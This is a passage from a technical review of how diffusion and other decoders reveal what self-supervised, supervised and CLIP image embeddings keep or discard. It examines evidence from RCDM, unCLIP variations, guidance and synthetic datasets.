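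This result depends less on the quality of the decoder than any other obtained with RCDM. The decoder's only inputs are the embedding and random noise, so if grey photographs give grey samples and colour photographs give colour samples, the two embeddings must differ, even if the decoder is badly trained. Three samples are enough for greyscale. If one training photograph in fifty were grey, a decoder that made no use of greyness in h would produce three grey samples in a row with a probability of 0.02³, or 8 in a million. Because invariance is a claim about every photograph, one clear exception refutes it. Measuring how strongly backbones respond to colour in general would take many photographs.

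The negative results in the table are weaker evidence. If samples do not follow an edit, the decoder may simply not have learned to use the information. A vertical shift is also hard to see in three samples if objects already vary a little in position. Even if the backbone is insensitive to vertical shifts, its training may not be the reason. Every ResNet-50 ends by averaging its features over all positions in the image, which removes much of the information about location however the network was trained.

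For greyscale, there is direct evidence that the projector samples do not indicate lost information. Chen and colleagues trained small classifiers to distinguish grey pictures from colour ones, and these were right 99.3% of the time from SimCLR's h and 97.4% of the time from z. Always choosing the more common answer would give 80%, so the projector of their SimCLR network kept this attribute almost perfectly. Bordes and colleagues decoded a network from a different training run, so the two results do not strictly conflict. But a more likely explanation is that greyness makes only a small difference to z. A classifier trained to detect that difference can find it, but a decoder trained mostly on colour photographs might not learn it, because doing so would barely reduce the decoder's loss.

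### Known factors and measured distances

Bordes and colleagues observed that researchers who want to measure invariance usually need a data set labelled with the pose, lighting and so on of every picture. They hoped that RCDM would make this unnecessary. A few months later, three of them and two co-authors built such a data set, which provides an independent check on the contrast between backbone and projector.

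In *Guillotine Regularization*, Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) used 3D models to render scenes that each contained one object, a floor and a spotlight. They controlled the object's rotation, the floor's hue, and the spotlight's hue and position. They then froze a network trained with SimCLR and fitted linear regressions to predict each factor from each layer's output.

The factors were easiest to predict from layers before the projector, but the best layer varied. Rotation was easiest to predict from the last block of the backbone and the spotlight's hue from the block before it, so hue was already becoming harder to predict within the backbone. Information is lost gradually, and earlier for some attributes than for others, whereas in RCDM the backbone appears to keep everything and the projector to lose it. The regressions do not rely on visual judgement, although they too detect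 only information in linear form.

The same work shows that the projector's behaviour depends heavily on training details. Its networks had projectors with three layers of 2,048 units and were trained for 100 passes through the data. In some of them, the gap in ImageNet accuracy between backbone and projector reached about 30 points, compared with 8 to 10 points in the RCDM comparison. When the researchers varied SimCLR's constant τ, or the learning rates of Barlow Twins and another method, BYOL, the projector's accuracy changed a lot while the backbone's stayed almost the same. Samples from a SimCLR projector therefore describe only that trained network, and another SimCLR network with an equally good backbone could have a projector that discards much more or much less.

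The choice of projector layer also matters. For SimCLR, a probe on the backbone did best on full ImageNet, but a probe on the projector's first layer did best on satellite photographs, computer-generated scenes of simple objects, and ImageNet with only 1% of the labels. The projector's layers discard information step by step, and RCDM's 2021 comparison used only the final layer's output.

*Guillotine Regularization* examines this sequence with RCDM itself, using a separate decoder for the backbone and for each of the three projector layers. With ordinary SimCLR training, samples made from a photograph of a golden retriever lost the breed in the last projector layers. The researchers then trained SimCLR with matching pairs made of two photographs from the same ImageNet class, instead of two altered copies of one photograph. With this network, samples from every layer showed the same breed,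 and the projector now did much better than the backbone in linear probes on ImageNet. A projector tends to discard whatever differs within matching pairs, and two photographs of golden retrievers share a breed. The samples again come from a single dog, but here they are supported by probe results from a whole data set.

Visual evidence for the contrast also predates RCDM. *Guillotine Regularization* recounts that Appalaraju and colleagues inverted both kinds of embedding in 2020 with a deep image prior, an untrained network fitted to a single embedding. They too judged that the backbone's features looked more useful for classification than the projector's. Two such different methods are unlikely to produce the same contrast by accident. When Bordes and colleagues compared the two methods, they found the deep image prior's pictures poorer and less informative. For example, RCDM showed clearly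 that the network trained on labels ignores backgrounds, which was hard to tell from the deep image prior's pictures.

One can also test invariance by measuring how far an edit moves the embedding, which requires no decoder, classifier or regression. In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) computed the cosine similarity between the embeddings of a written character, such as a letter, and its rotated copy. They tested CLIP, DINOv2, the related caption-trained encoder SigLIP, and the image encoder of Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures.

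All four encoders gave similar embeddings for rotations of up to about 30 degrees, but similarity fell at larger angles. It fell most for DINOv2, particularly on letters in Times New Roman, and stayed relatively high for SigLIP and Qwen2.5-VL. Similarity fell fairly steadily for printed and handwritten English letters. For characters from Omniglot, a collection of 50 scripts including rare ones such as Glagolitic, it sometimes rose again as the angle increased. This could happen if some characters resemble their upright forms more at 90 degrees than at 45.

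These measurements agree with the finding that backbones register changes in geometry, and they extend it to other encoders, some newer than those RCDM decoded. They are weaker evidence on whether backbones stay sensitive to changes that training is meant to make them ignore, because CLIP's training does not push it to ignore rotation, and Qiu and colleagues did not compare backbones with projectors.

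Cosine similarity also has no natural scale. A drop from 1 to 0.8 is small if two unrelated characters have a similarity of 0.3, but large if theirs is 0.85. A distance doesn't show what has changed, either. If rotating a letter moves its embedding, the change may encode the angle, or it may make the embedding more like that of a different letter. Samples from a decoder could distinguish these two cases.

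High similarity does not guarantee that a system treats two pictures as the same, either. Qiu and colleagues tested the smaller version of Qwen2.5-VL on pairs of Omniglot characters, asking whether the second could be a rotated copy of the first. It recognised only 2% of the true pairs, although its image encoder was one of the two whose embeddings changed less. The model answered "no" to nearly everything, so the failure may come from the language part of the system.

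### An attacked dog that decodes as a lion

Bordes and colleagues also used RCDM to look at adversarial images, which are pictures with a small, deliberate alteration that makes a classifier give a wrong answer. They followed a design that Rombach and colleagues had used with their own sampler. First they trained a linear classifier on top of each frozen encoder. Then they altered a photograph of a dog with the fast gradient sign method:

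x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL).

L is the classifier's loss for the answer "lion", and ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixels. Every pixel value moves by the same amount ε, in whichever direction makes "lion" more probable. Finally, they encoded the altered picture and drew samples from its embedding.

With the encoder trained on labels, the samples showed lions even when ε was too small for a person to notice the alteration, and the classifier's prediction also changed to "lion". With SimCLR and SwAV, a self-supervised method based on clustering, the samples continued to show dogs, sometimes of another breed, until ε exceeded 0.5 and the alteration was obvious.

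The decoder's samples show lions, which suggests that the attack moved the embedding well into the region where photographs of lions usually lie. If the embedding had moved just across the boundary between the two classes, the classifier could still have switched from "dog" to "lion", but the decoder would probably have generated something doglike or a mixture.

They also expose a limit of the invariance reading. The altered photograph shows a dog, but all the samples from its embedding show lions, so under that reading the embedding encodes a lion. The decoder has practically no chance of generating the altered photograph, because photographs with this kind of pixel pattern don't occur in the training data. Samples from p(x|h) describe the natural images that share an embedding, and they can be wrong about an image constructed to exploit the encoder.

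Bordes and colleagues concluded from this experiment that self-supervised embeddings are more robust than supervised ones to small adversarial changes. The evidence is thin, because the figures show the attack on a single dog and the fast gradient sign method takes only one step. Attacks that recompute the gradient many times are usually much stronger, and an encoder that withstands one step may fail against twenty. The natural way to measure robustness is to count how often such attacks succeed over thousands of photographs, which requires no decoder. Another result suggests that the supervised embeddings are easier to disturb. When Bordes and colleagues re-encoded ordinary samples, the original photograph had an average rank of 5.65 among the nearest neighbours for the supervised encoder, compared with 1.16 or better for the self-supervised ones.

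### Switching off parts of an embedding

The last group of experiments changes the embedding instead of the picture. If particular numbers in h stand for particular things, setting them to zero should remove those things from the samples. The outputs of a ResNet-50 backbone are never negative, so a zero means that a feature was absent everywhere in the picture.

Bordes and colleagues started with the SimCLR embedding of a photograph of a dog wearing clothes. They found the photographs with the most similar embeddings and noted which of the 2,048 dimensions were most often non-zero among them. Only one of these photographs showed clothes, so the shared dimensions should represent the dog and its surroundings. When they set those dimensions to zero in the original embedding, RCDM generated images of various clothes without a dog. They then replaced the same dimensions with the values from a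 photograph of a different, unclothed dog, and RCDM generated that dog in various clothes.

The same procedure had a different effect on another photograph. Removing the most common dimensions kept the dog but replaced its background with varied, unnatural scenery. Substituting values from a second photograph changed the dog's pose as well as its background, which shows that the separation is incomplete. When Bordes and colleagues removed the least common dimensions instead, the background stayed fixed and the breed changed from sample to sample. What a mask removes therefore depends on what the photograph's neighbours have in common, and the 2,048 numbers have no fixed division into object and background.

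These pictures are the most striking in the paper and probably the hardest to interpret. An embedding with chosen numbers set to zero may not be the embedding of any photograph, and the decoder was never trained on such vectors, but it will still produce a picture. Bordes and colleagues also decoded points on the line between the embeddings of a pug and an espresso, and obtained recognisable pictures that combined the two. A plausible picture therefore does not show that the encoder would ever produce the vector behind it. We could test the masked embeddings by encoding the generated pictures of clothes and checking whether the results resemble the masked vectors, or by training a classifier for dog breeds and seeing whether it fails once the mask is applied.

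*Towards Better Understanding of Self-Supervised Representations*, which generates no pictures, gives some support to the masking experiments' assumption that single dimensions can be meaningful. It examines SimCLR, SwAV, BYOL and MoCo v2 and, without using class labels, identifies individual features that are highly active for particular groups of photographs and correspond to visible attributes. Keeping only features of this kind shrinks the embedding by up to 50% with no significant loss of accuracy in linear classification. But if half of an embedding is enough to classify a picture, the other half may repeat much of the same information. Setting some dimensions to zero could then stop RCDM from generating a dog even though a classifier could still detect the dog from the remaining dimensions.

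## Encoders whose invariances were known or expected in advance

When Bordes and colleagues sampled from an embedding, they usually did not know in advance which attributes should vary. Encoders with predictable invariances allow a fairer test of the invariance reading. For example, an encoder trained only to name digits does not need their colour, so samples from its embeddings should vary in colour. Several groups ran such tests, some before diffusion decoders existed.

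Achille and Soatto trained a classifier on 32×32-pixel face photographs from CelebA, where each picture has 40 yes-or-no labels such as "smiling". They added noise to the classifier's weights and penalised the information that the weights held about the training data, with a constant β setting the strength of the penalty. Their theory predicts that as β rises, the embedding keeps less of the information that the labels don't require. The embedding has 6,144 numbers, twice as many as the picture, so its size can't explain any loss of information.

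They then used the adversarial method to train a generator that produces realistic faces matching a given embedding. With a small β, the faces resembled the original photographs, including their backgrounds. As β rose, backgrounds and hairstyles became more random, while hair colour, sex and expression still matched the originals.

The theory predicts the result for backgrounds, because the labels do not describe them. It is less clear whether it predicts the result for hairstyle, since CelebA has labels for bangs, wavy hair and straight hair. The classifier may have discarded the information for these labels under a tight limit, or the generator may have rendered hair poorly. Achille and Soatto describe the embedding as the generator's only input, so all the variety in its pictures comes from noise in the embedding.

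They also checked the trend without a generator. They covered handwritten digits with ten small squares at random positions and trained a classifier to name the digits. A second network learned to judge whether an embedding h and a pattern of squares n belonged together, which gave an estimate of their mutual information, I(h;n). The estimate fell as β rose, while the information about the digit stayed constant. This supports the theory, although the network and images differed from those in the face experiment.

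### Separating an embedding from what it leaves out

Rombach and colleagues built a sampler with its own source of randomness. They first trained an autoencoder. Its encoder E compresses a picture into a code a = E(x), which has 128 numbers in most of their experiments, and its decoder D turns the code back into a picture. The code should contain nearly everything visible in the picture, whether or not the embedding h records it. An invertible network t then uses h to convert the code into a remainder v of the same length, and can also run backwards:

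v = t(a | h), a = t⁻¹(v | h).

The network has 20 blocks. Each block splits its input into two halves, then rescales and shifts one half by amounts computed from h and the other half. It then swaps the roles of the two halves and repeats the step. Each step is exactly reversible because the half used to compute the amounts is unchanged, so the same amounts can be computed again.

Training leaves E and the encoder under study unchanged and minimises the average of

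½‖v‖² − log |det ∂v/∂a|.

The first term pulls v towards zero. The second favors a t that spreads nearby codes apart, which prevents t from mapping every code to zero. With ideal training, v follows the same normal distribution whatever h is, so v contains no information about h and describes only what h does not determine.

To sample an image, one draws a random v, computes the code a = t⁻¹(v | h) and decodes it with D. If h determines the colour of an object, the object has that colour in every decoded image. Otherwise, its colour changes with v.

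The samples can't show details that the autoencoder fails to store, even if h contains them. But the same autoencoder is used for every encoder and layer, so it can't cause the differences between two sets of samples. The pictures also stay realistic when h contains little information. For AlexNet, their FID rose only from 23.6 at the last convolutional layer to 27.4 at the final class probabilities. With a decoder that returns one picture per embedding, FID rose from 25.2 to 352.6.

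### Digits in random colours

Rombach and colleagues tested their sampler on ColorMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the digit and the background have random, independent colours. They trained SqueezeNet, a small classifier, to name the digit. The colours are independent of the digit, so samples can't keep a colour merely because it usually accompanies that digit.

They saved SqueezeNet at 20 points between the start of training and step 40,000, and trained a sampler for each. A second invertible network rearranged the autoencoder's code into separate groups of numbers for the digit, its colour, the background colour and everything else. It was trained on pairs of pictures that shared one of these attributes. To measure how much of each group's variance the embedding explained, they held v fixed, varied h across pictures, and compared the resulting variance with the total.

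| Attribute | Variance explained by h at step 4,000 | Variance explained by h at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Digit | 2.57% | 36.08% |
| Background colour | 38.44% | 2.76% |

At step 4,000, samples from one embedding showed different digits. At step 36,000, they showed the same digit, and the background colour no longer depended on the embedding. Most of the change came between steps 10,000 and 15,000.

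The result for digits has independent support, because the share of variance explained by h rose with the classifier's accuracy. The result for colour rests more on expectation. Rombach and colleagues point out that the network could have kept colour in its embedding and ignored it only in the last layer. A probe for colour at each of the 20 points would show whether the embedding lost it.

The early result for digits may also be misleading. A classifier can often recognise simple digits from the output of an untrained network, so the embedding at step 4,000 probably contained some information about the digit that the sampler did not use. The percentages also do not measure information directly. At step 36,000 the samples kept the digit, but the embedding explained only 36% of the variance in the digit group, presumably because the percentages also reflect how the digit is written.

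Another test compared two ResNet-50 encoders that were expected to differ. Earlier experiments on how networks classify altered pictures had suggested that a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet relies mainly on texture, and that training it on stylised copies of ImageNet, which have misleading textures, makes it rely on shape. Samples from the two networks' embeddings fit this prediction. With the standard network, patches of pure texture produced pictures of the corresponding object, but stylised photographs produced nothing recognisable. With the network trained on stylised pictures, even sketches produced realistic pictures of the right object. The two networks have the same architecture, so the difference most likely comes from their training.

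### Faces that kept their glasses

FaceNet, a face recognition network, learns to give photographs of the same person similar embeddings. It should therefore discard pose and, ideally, anything a person can put on or take off. Rombach and colleagues drew 250 samples for each of 100 photographs at several of its layers and measured how much the pixels varied. The variance grew roughly exponentially with depth, and pose varied more at deeper layers, as expected. But glasses persisted at every layer and were still visible in the average of the samples.

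If all 250 samples from an embedding show glasses, chance is an unlikely explanation. Assuming a perfect decoder, at most about 1.2% of the faces with that embedding lack glasses, with 95% confidence. Correlation with identity is a more serious alternative. People who wear glasses in one photograph tend to wear them in others, so an embedding that recorded only identity would still carry information about glasses.

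An editing experiment helps to rule this out. Rombach and colleagues changed one attribute of a face at a time (hair colour, glasses, gender, beard, age or smile) and passed the edited face through FaceNet. The embedding was particularly sensitive to gender and glasses. The edits were not perfectly isolated, since changing gender also changed hair length, but they suggest that FaceNet responds to the glasses themselves. Rombach and colleagues inferred that FaceNet may fail to recognise people who put glasses on. Pairs of photographs of the same person with and without glasses would test this directly.

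### An approximate invariance that the pictures missed

A simulated cell offers a stricter test, because a formula determines its response. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) models a "complex cell" of the visual cortex, which responds to stripes of a particular width and orientation. Its response stays at or above 80% of the maximum wherever the light and dark bands fall.

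Cadena and colleagues started from random noise and searched for pictures that maximise the cell's response. Four of six searches ended at the same picture, with the bands in the one position that produces a slightly stronger response. A viewer would have concluded that the position mattered. When the researchers also rewarded the pictures for differing from one another, the positions spread evenly over the whole range and the response fell only slightly. In VGG-19, an image classifier, the same reward increased the smallest distance between pictures 2- to 100-fold, while the response of the unit under study fell by at most 10%.

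This method searches for the strongest response of a single unit, so its failure does not apply directly to samples from p(x|h). But a precise diffusion decoder could also hide an approximate invariance by keeping the stripes in place even if moving them would change h only slightly.

### Content, style and training with crops alone

For self-supervised encoders, the augmentations suggest what training should discard. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma et al., 2021) formalizes this by modeling each picture as a smooth, invertible function of hidden content variables c and style variables s. In this model, augmentation leaves the content unchanged and changes a random subset of the style variables. Each style variable must have some chance of changing, over a continuous range of values.

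Suppose an encoder g outputs as many numbers between 0 and 1 as there are content variables, and minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² − H(g(x)),

where x′ is an altered copy of x and H is the entropy, which is largest when the outputs spread evenly. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that the output then contains all the information about content and nothing else. If it depended on a style variable, two copies could have different outputs and the first term would be above zero. If it ignored part of the content, too few variables would remain to spread all its numbers evenly. SimCLR's loss approximates this expression when each batch contains very many wrong partners.

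The theorem covers only the vector that the loss compares, normally the projector's output, so it is compatible with RCDM's evidence that backbones keep colour. "Content" here means whatever the augmentations preserve, useful or not. If cropping is the only augmentation, a photograph's overall colours are mostly content, while an object's shape is partly style because a crop can cut off part of the object.

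Bordes and colleagues trained an encoder with VICReg, using cropping as the only augmentation. A linear probe on its embeddings classified 95% of the training pictures correctly but only about 20% of new ones. To find out why, they trained RCDM on the embeddings. Samples made from a picture of a guitar had its colours but not its shape. The researchers concluded that the encoder had learned only colour and texture.

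Von Kügelgen and colleagues obtained a very similar result without a decoder. They created Causal3DIdent, a set of computer-rendered scenes with seven kinds of object and known positions, rotations and hues. They trained a ResNet-18 with SimCLR's loss under various augmentations and tried to predict each of these properties from the network's eight-number output. In the table, 1 means perfect prediction, and random guessing would score about 0.14 for the kind of object.

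| Augmentation | Kind of object | Object position | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

With crops alone, the encoder records the background hue perfectly and the kind of object poorly or not at all. Adding colour distortion reverses this. These results agree with the VICReg samples even though the loss, the images and the measurement method were all different, which is good evidence that those samples reflect the encoder and not just a weak decoder.

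The VICReg encoder may retain more than "only colour and texture". If the probe had to choose among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, 20% accuracy is 200 times chance. Colour and texture could explain much of that, since many classes have typical colours, but a few pictures without a recognisable guitar don't rule out some information about shape. The theorem doesn't settle this either, because RCDM decoded the output of the ResNet-50 backbone.

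The theory also predicts the effects of real augmentations imperfectly. Distorting colours should not change the kind of object, yet after training with colour distortion alone, the kind of object could be predicted with a score of only 0.42. The score was 1.00 when von Kügelgen and colleagues re-rendered the scene with new hues instead of altering the finished image. Object position was still fairly predictable after training with crops and colour distortion, although cropping moves the object within the frame.

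Samples can be misleading even when the encoder follows the theory closely. In a simulation with five content and five style variables, the encoder's output predicted content almost perfectly in every setting. It explained only 7% of the variance in style when style was independent of content, but 80% when style depended on content. In the second case, samples from a perfect decoder would vary little in style even though the encoder responds only to content, just as the fruit encoder's banana samples were nearly all yellow.

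### From colour to shape during training

In a second experiment, Bordes and colleagues used VICReg to study how embeddings change during training. They expected the encoder to learn easy features such as colour first and shapes later. They trained a new decoder for each of three encoders, taken after 1, 5 and 50 epochs (passes through the training data). With the one-epoch encoder, the decoder produced vehicles in similar colours from the embedding of a parrot. Shapes were better defined after five epochs and became more precise later.

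SqueezeNet's samples on ColorMNIST showed the same order, with colour appearing before the object. But in both experiments, the early embeddings may have contained shape information in a form that the decoder couldn't use. The researchers also knew which pattern they were looking for when they judged the pictures. A probe for object class at each of the three training times would be a simple independent check.

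### Synthetic images with known factors

Causal3DIdent suggests a proper test of a diffusion decoder, which would be to draw many samples from an embedding, measure which factors vary, and compare them with the factors the encoder is known to ignore. No published work seems to run this full test, though recent work covers parts of it.

The closest study is *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, by Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026). They trained diffusion decoders on frozen encoders, including a ResNet-18 that had learned the known factors of synthetic pictures. In one set, the pictures contain an average of four numbers each, out of 1,000 possible three-digit numbers. They used a sparse autoencoder, which splits embeddings into many rarely active features, to find a direction for each number. When they switched off one direction and decoded the result,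 that number disappeared and the neighbouring numbers stayed intact.

This shows that a diffusion decoder can render encoded attributes accurately. It doesn't test whether discarded attributes vary, because Bender and colleagues do not draw fresh noise for each image. They recover the noise that reproduces the original image and reuse it after the edit, so details missing from the embedding stay the same by design.

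*ELROND* (2026) has known variation but no encoder. Its diffusion model generates pictures of a triangle, square or circle from a hand-made vector of nine numbers. The vector sets the shape and how widely its colour, size and position may vary. Two other recent papers test encoders without using diffusion decoders. *Self-Supervised Learning from Structural Invariance* (2026) uses regression and image retrieval on rendered teapots with ten known factors. *Towards a Unified Representation Evaluation Framework Beyond Downstream Tasks* (2025) changes the hue, saturation or brightness of pictures and measures how similar their embeddings remain.

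A decoder could also face a known answer without synthetic pictures, because any encoder f can be given an exact invariance. Averaging the embeddings of a photograph and its mirror image,

f′(x) = ½ [f(x) + f(mirrored x)],

gives an encoder that cannot distinguish the two, since mirroring only swaps the terms. If the decoder's training photographs include mirror images equally often, dogs in its samples should face left and right equally often. Seven samples of a dog in profile would all face the same way only 1.6% of the time, so a decoder that regularly produced such sets would be at fault.

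Converting photographs to greyscale before encoding them is equally certain to remove colour. Samples should then show cars in many colours but nearly always green grass, as in Dosovitskiy and Brox's reconstructions from greyscale features.

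## Decoding CLIP embeddings: image variations, guidance and attribute binding

OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 (2022) uses a design called unCLIP, in which a "prior" model turns a caption into a CLIP image embedding and a diffusion decoder turns that embedding into images. Ramesh and colleagues also presented the decoder as a tool for seeing which features of an image CLIP's embedding keeps and which it discards. Researchers still use such decoders for this, although unCLIP is now mainly of historical interest as a text-to-image method. The unCLIP decoder's samples are harder to interpret than RCDM's, mostly because of how Ramesh and colleagues generated them.

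### How the embedding reaches the picture

The decoder is a diffusion model with 3.5 billion parameters, adapted from OpenAI's earlier text-to-image model GLIDE. It receives the CLIP embedding, z_i, in two ways. One trained layer converts z_i into a vector and adds it to the vector that encodes the time step. Another converts z_i into four extra tokens, vectors that the network's attention layers use alongside the words of a caption. Attention lets each region of the picture use the tokens differently, whereas RCDM's normalisation layers apply the same adjustment everywhere.

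Anyone studying z_i has to leave out the optional caption, for the same reason that RCDM receives no class label.

The decoder produces a 64×64-pixel image. Two more diffusion models enlarge it, first to 256×256 and then to 1,024×1,024, and they receive the smaller image but not the embedding. Any detail too fine to show at 64×64 therefore comes from these upsamplers, so its variation across samples is not evidence about what CLIP encodes.

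Ramesh and colleagues used their own CLIP model, which is larger than those Radford and colleagues released. They trained it on about 650 million images, and its embeddings have 1,024 numbers. Their samples are therefore evidence about this model rather than the released ones.

### Noise that remembers the picture

To make variations of a picture, Ramesh and colleagues first encode it as a pair (z_i, x_T), where z_i is its CLIP embedding and x_T is a noise image from which the decoder, given z_i, reproduces the original. They find x_T by running the sampler backwards, adding the predicted noise at each step instead of removing it.

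The sampler is DDIM (Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models), a generalisation of the one by Ho and colleagues. At each step it uses the predicted noise ε_θ to estimate the clean picture x̂₀, and then puts back a smaller amount of noise:

xₜ₋₁ = √ᾱₜ₋₁ · x̂₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ₋₁ − σₜ²) · ε_θ(xₜ, t, z_i) + σₜz.

Some of the noise it puts back is the noise the network just predicted, and the rest, σₜz, is fresh. The setting η scales σₜ. With η = 1, this is the sampler of Ho and colleagues. With η = 0, there is no fresh noise, so z_i and x_T fully determine the image.

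Ramesh and colleagues made their variations with η above 0 and describe the results as centred on the original image. They argue that as η increases, the variations show which information the embedding kept, because it stays the same across samples, and which it discarded, because it changes.

This argument does not account for x_T, which by construction holds whatever the decoder needs to rebuild the picture and cannot get from z_i. If η is small, an attribute may stay fixed because x_T carries it, even though CLIP discarded it.

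A one-pixel picture shows how large the effect can be. Suppose its brightness is normally distributed with variance 1, and z_i contains no information about it. With an ideal network and many small steps, the correlation between the original's brightness and a variation's is c^(η²), where c is the fraction of the original contrast that survives full noising. In the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, c is about 0.006.

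| η | Correlation between original and variation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 0.006 |

At η = 0.25, a viewer would see that the brightness is largely preserved and conclude that CLIP had recorded it. At η = 1, the variations have almost no link to x_T and are ordinary samples from p(x|z_i). Schedules that leave less contrast give lower correlations at intermediate settings but show the same pattern.

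Ramesh and colleagues specify only that η is greater than 0, so x_T may have helped preserve the attributes that persist in their published variations, such as the clock in every variation of the surreal painting. Those attributes are therefore weak evidence about CLIP. The attributes that change, such as shape and orientation, are better evidence, because they changed even though x_T could have helped preserve them.

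*There and Back Again* (Staniszewski, Kuciński and Deja, 2024) compared recovered noise with real noise in several diffusion models and found clear traces of the source picture, so x_T may not be close enough to random noise to ignore. The average of the strongest correlations between nearby pixels was about 0.04 in real noise, but in recovered noise it was 0.16 for a version of ADM and 0.50 for DeepFloyd IF. The coarse shapes of objects were visible in the recovered noise, and smooth areas such as sky were too uniform.

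Staniszewski and colleagues traced these patterns to errors in the first few backward steps and largely removed them by replacing those steps with ordinary noising. This makes the noise look more random but doesn't solve the problem here, because even a perfectly recovered x_T determines the picture when η = 0. The simple solution is to draw a new random x_T for every sample, as in ordinary diffusion sampling.

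### An apple labelled "iPod"

CLIP is vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which someone writes a misleading word on an object. Ramesh and colleagues used a photograph of a Granny Smith apple with a label reading "iPod". Their CLIP model gave "iPod" a probability of 99.98% and "Granny Smith" 0.02%, but the decoder still usually produced apples from the embedding and never produced an iPod. When the label read "pizza", the model still gave "Granny Smith" 94.33%.

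CLIP's probabilities exaggerate small differences in similarity, which helps explain this result. CLIP multiplies the cosine similarity between the picture and each caption by a constant, about 100 in the models that Radford and colleagues released, and then exponentiates. With that constant, odds of 5,000 to 1 require a difference in similarity of only ln(5,000)/100, or about 0.085. A near-zero probability for the apple caption therefore shows only that another caption fits slightly better. The embedding can still lie close to both captions and contain plenty of information about the apple.

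The samples are less convincing because they may not have started from random noise. Ramesh and colleagues call them variations. If they were made like the paper's other variations, each started from the x_T of the labelled photograph, which could have supplied some of the apple's shape and colour.

Another experiment shows what different parts of the embedding contribute. Principal component analysis ranks the directions in which embeddings vary, called components, from most variation to least. The first 319 components rebuilt the 1,024-number embeddings with an average squared error below 1%. Ramesh and colleagues took the embeddings of a few pictures, rebuilt each from the first 20, 30, 40 and more components, up to 320, and decoded every version with the same random seed.

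With few components, the pictures showed the right general kinds of object, and adding more components produced their exact forms. In one scene, the pictures with few components showed food and perhaps a container, and those with more showed tomatoes and a bottle.

With a fixed seed, any change between one picture and the next comes from the added components, but it is hard to tell whether an attribute that stays constant comes from the embedding or the seed. *Beyond Pairwise Repulsion* (2026) notes that a diffusion model's first estimate of the clean picture, made from the starting noise, already contains the global layout, the dominant colours and the placement of objects. If the bottle stays on the left in every picture, the seed may be the reason.

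One picture per step is also too few to show what a component encodes. Adding the component may have supplied the information "tomatoes", or it may only have shifted the decoder from one plausible food to another. Decoding each shortened embedding from a dozen different seeds would distinguish these cases. But as with RCDM's masked embeddings, a shortened embedding may not match the embedding of any real photograph.

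### What guidance does to the spread

Ramesh and colleagues also used guidance, which RCDM does without. Plain conditional samples from text-to-image models tend to be incoherent and to match the prompt poorly, and guidance improves both. The usual form, classifier-free guidance, needs a network that can predict noise with or without the embedding. Ramesh and colleagues obtained one by blanking out the embedding in 10% of training steps. At each sampling step the network makes both predictions, and the sampler extrapolates from the one without the embedding past the one with it:

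ε̃ = ε_θ(xₜ, t) + γ · [ε_θ(xₜ, t, h) − ε_θ(xₜ, t)].

The weight γ sets the strength. A weight of 1 gives ordinary conditional sampling, and larger weights exaggerate whatever difference the embedding makes. The common justification is that the samples should then follow

p_γ(x|h) ∝ p(x|h)^γ · p(x)^(1−γ) ∝ p(x) · p(h|x)^γ,

so that the evidence in the embedding counts γ times.

For a perfect decoder, this idealised density would be the same as p(x|h), because an image either has the embedding h or doesn't, and counting that evidence three times changes nothing. Real decoders extract only imprecise evidence from h, so the guidance weight does affect the density.

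Suppose an attribute a, such as the size of a dog, follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 across all pictures, and the decoder extracts from h a reading of a with an error of variance 1. When normal distributions are multiplied, their precisions (one divided by the variance) add. Without guidance, the precision of a is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation across samples is 1/√2, or 0.71. At γ = 3 the reading counts three times, so the precision is 1 + 3 = 4 and the standard deviation falls to 0.50, which makes the sampled dogs more alike in size. Guidance also moves their mean size further from the overall average of 0. If the reading is 1, the mean rises from 0.50 to 0.75.

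Actual samplers narrow the spread further. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) solved an equivalent case exactly in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*. In the units used here, their formulas give a variance of (1 − 2^(1−2γ))/(2γ − 1) for the sampler of Ho and colleagues and 2^(−γ) for DDIM with η = 0.

| Weight γ | Idealised density | Ho and colleagues' sampler | DDIM, η = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
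| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.09 |

All entries are standard deviations. The two samplers agree without guidance and diverge with it, so neither can be drawing from the idealised density in general. If each halving of the standard deviation counts as one bit, an analyst judging the embedding by the spread would estimate that it carries half a bit about size at γ = 1 and 1.5 bits under DDIM at γ = 3, even though the embedding is the same. At γ = 1.25, the weight at which Ramesh and colleagues report their FID scores, the effect is slight, with standard deviations of 0.65 to 0.67.

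Guidance can make a two-valued attribute nearly constant across samples. Suppose left-facing and right-facing dogs are equally common, and the decoder gives "left" an 80% probability given the embedding. Without guidance, seven samples all face left 21% of the time. With guidance at γ = 3, the idealised probability of "left" rises to 0.8³/(0.8³ + 0.2³), or 98.5%, and all seven face left 90% of the time.

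Ramesh and colleagues reported that guidance barely reduced unCLIP's variety. As they increased it, GLIDE's pictures for a caption converged on one camera angle, colour and size, while unCLIP's kept their content. Human judges comparing grids of pictures for the same caption found unCLIP's more diverse than GLIDE's 70.5% of the time. But unCLIP's prior can supply different embeddings for one caption, and guiding the decoder can't remove the differences between those embeddings. Like the variety measured by RCDM's FID score, this variety comes from many embeddings. The invariance reading depends on variety within one embedding, which guidance can reduce, as calculated above.

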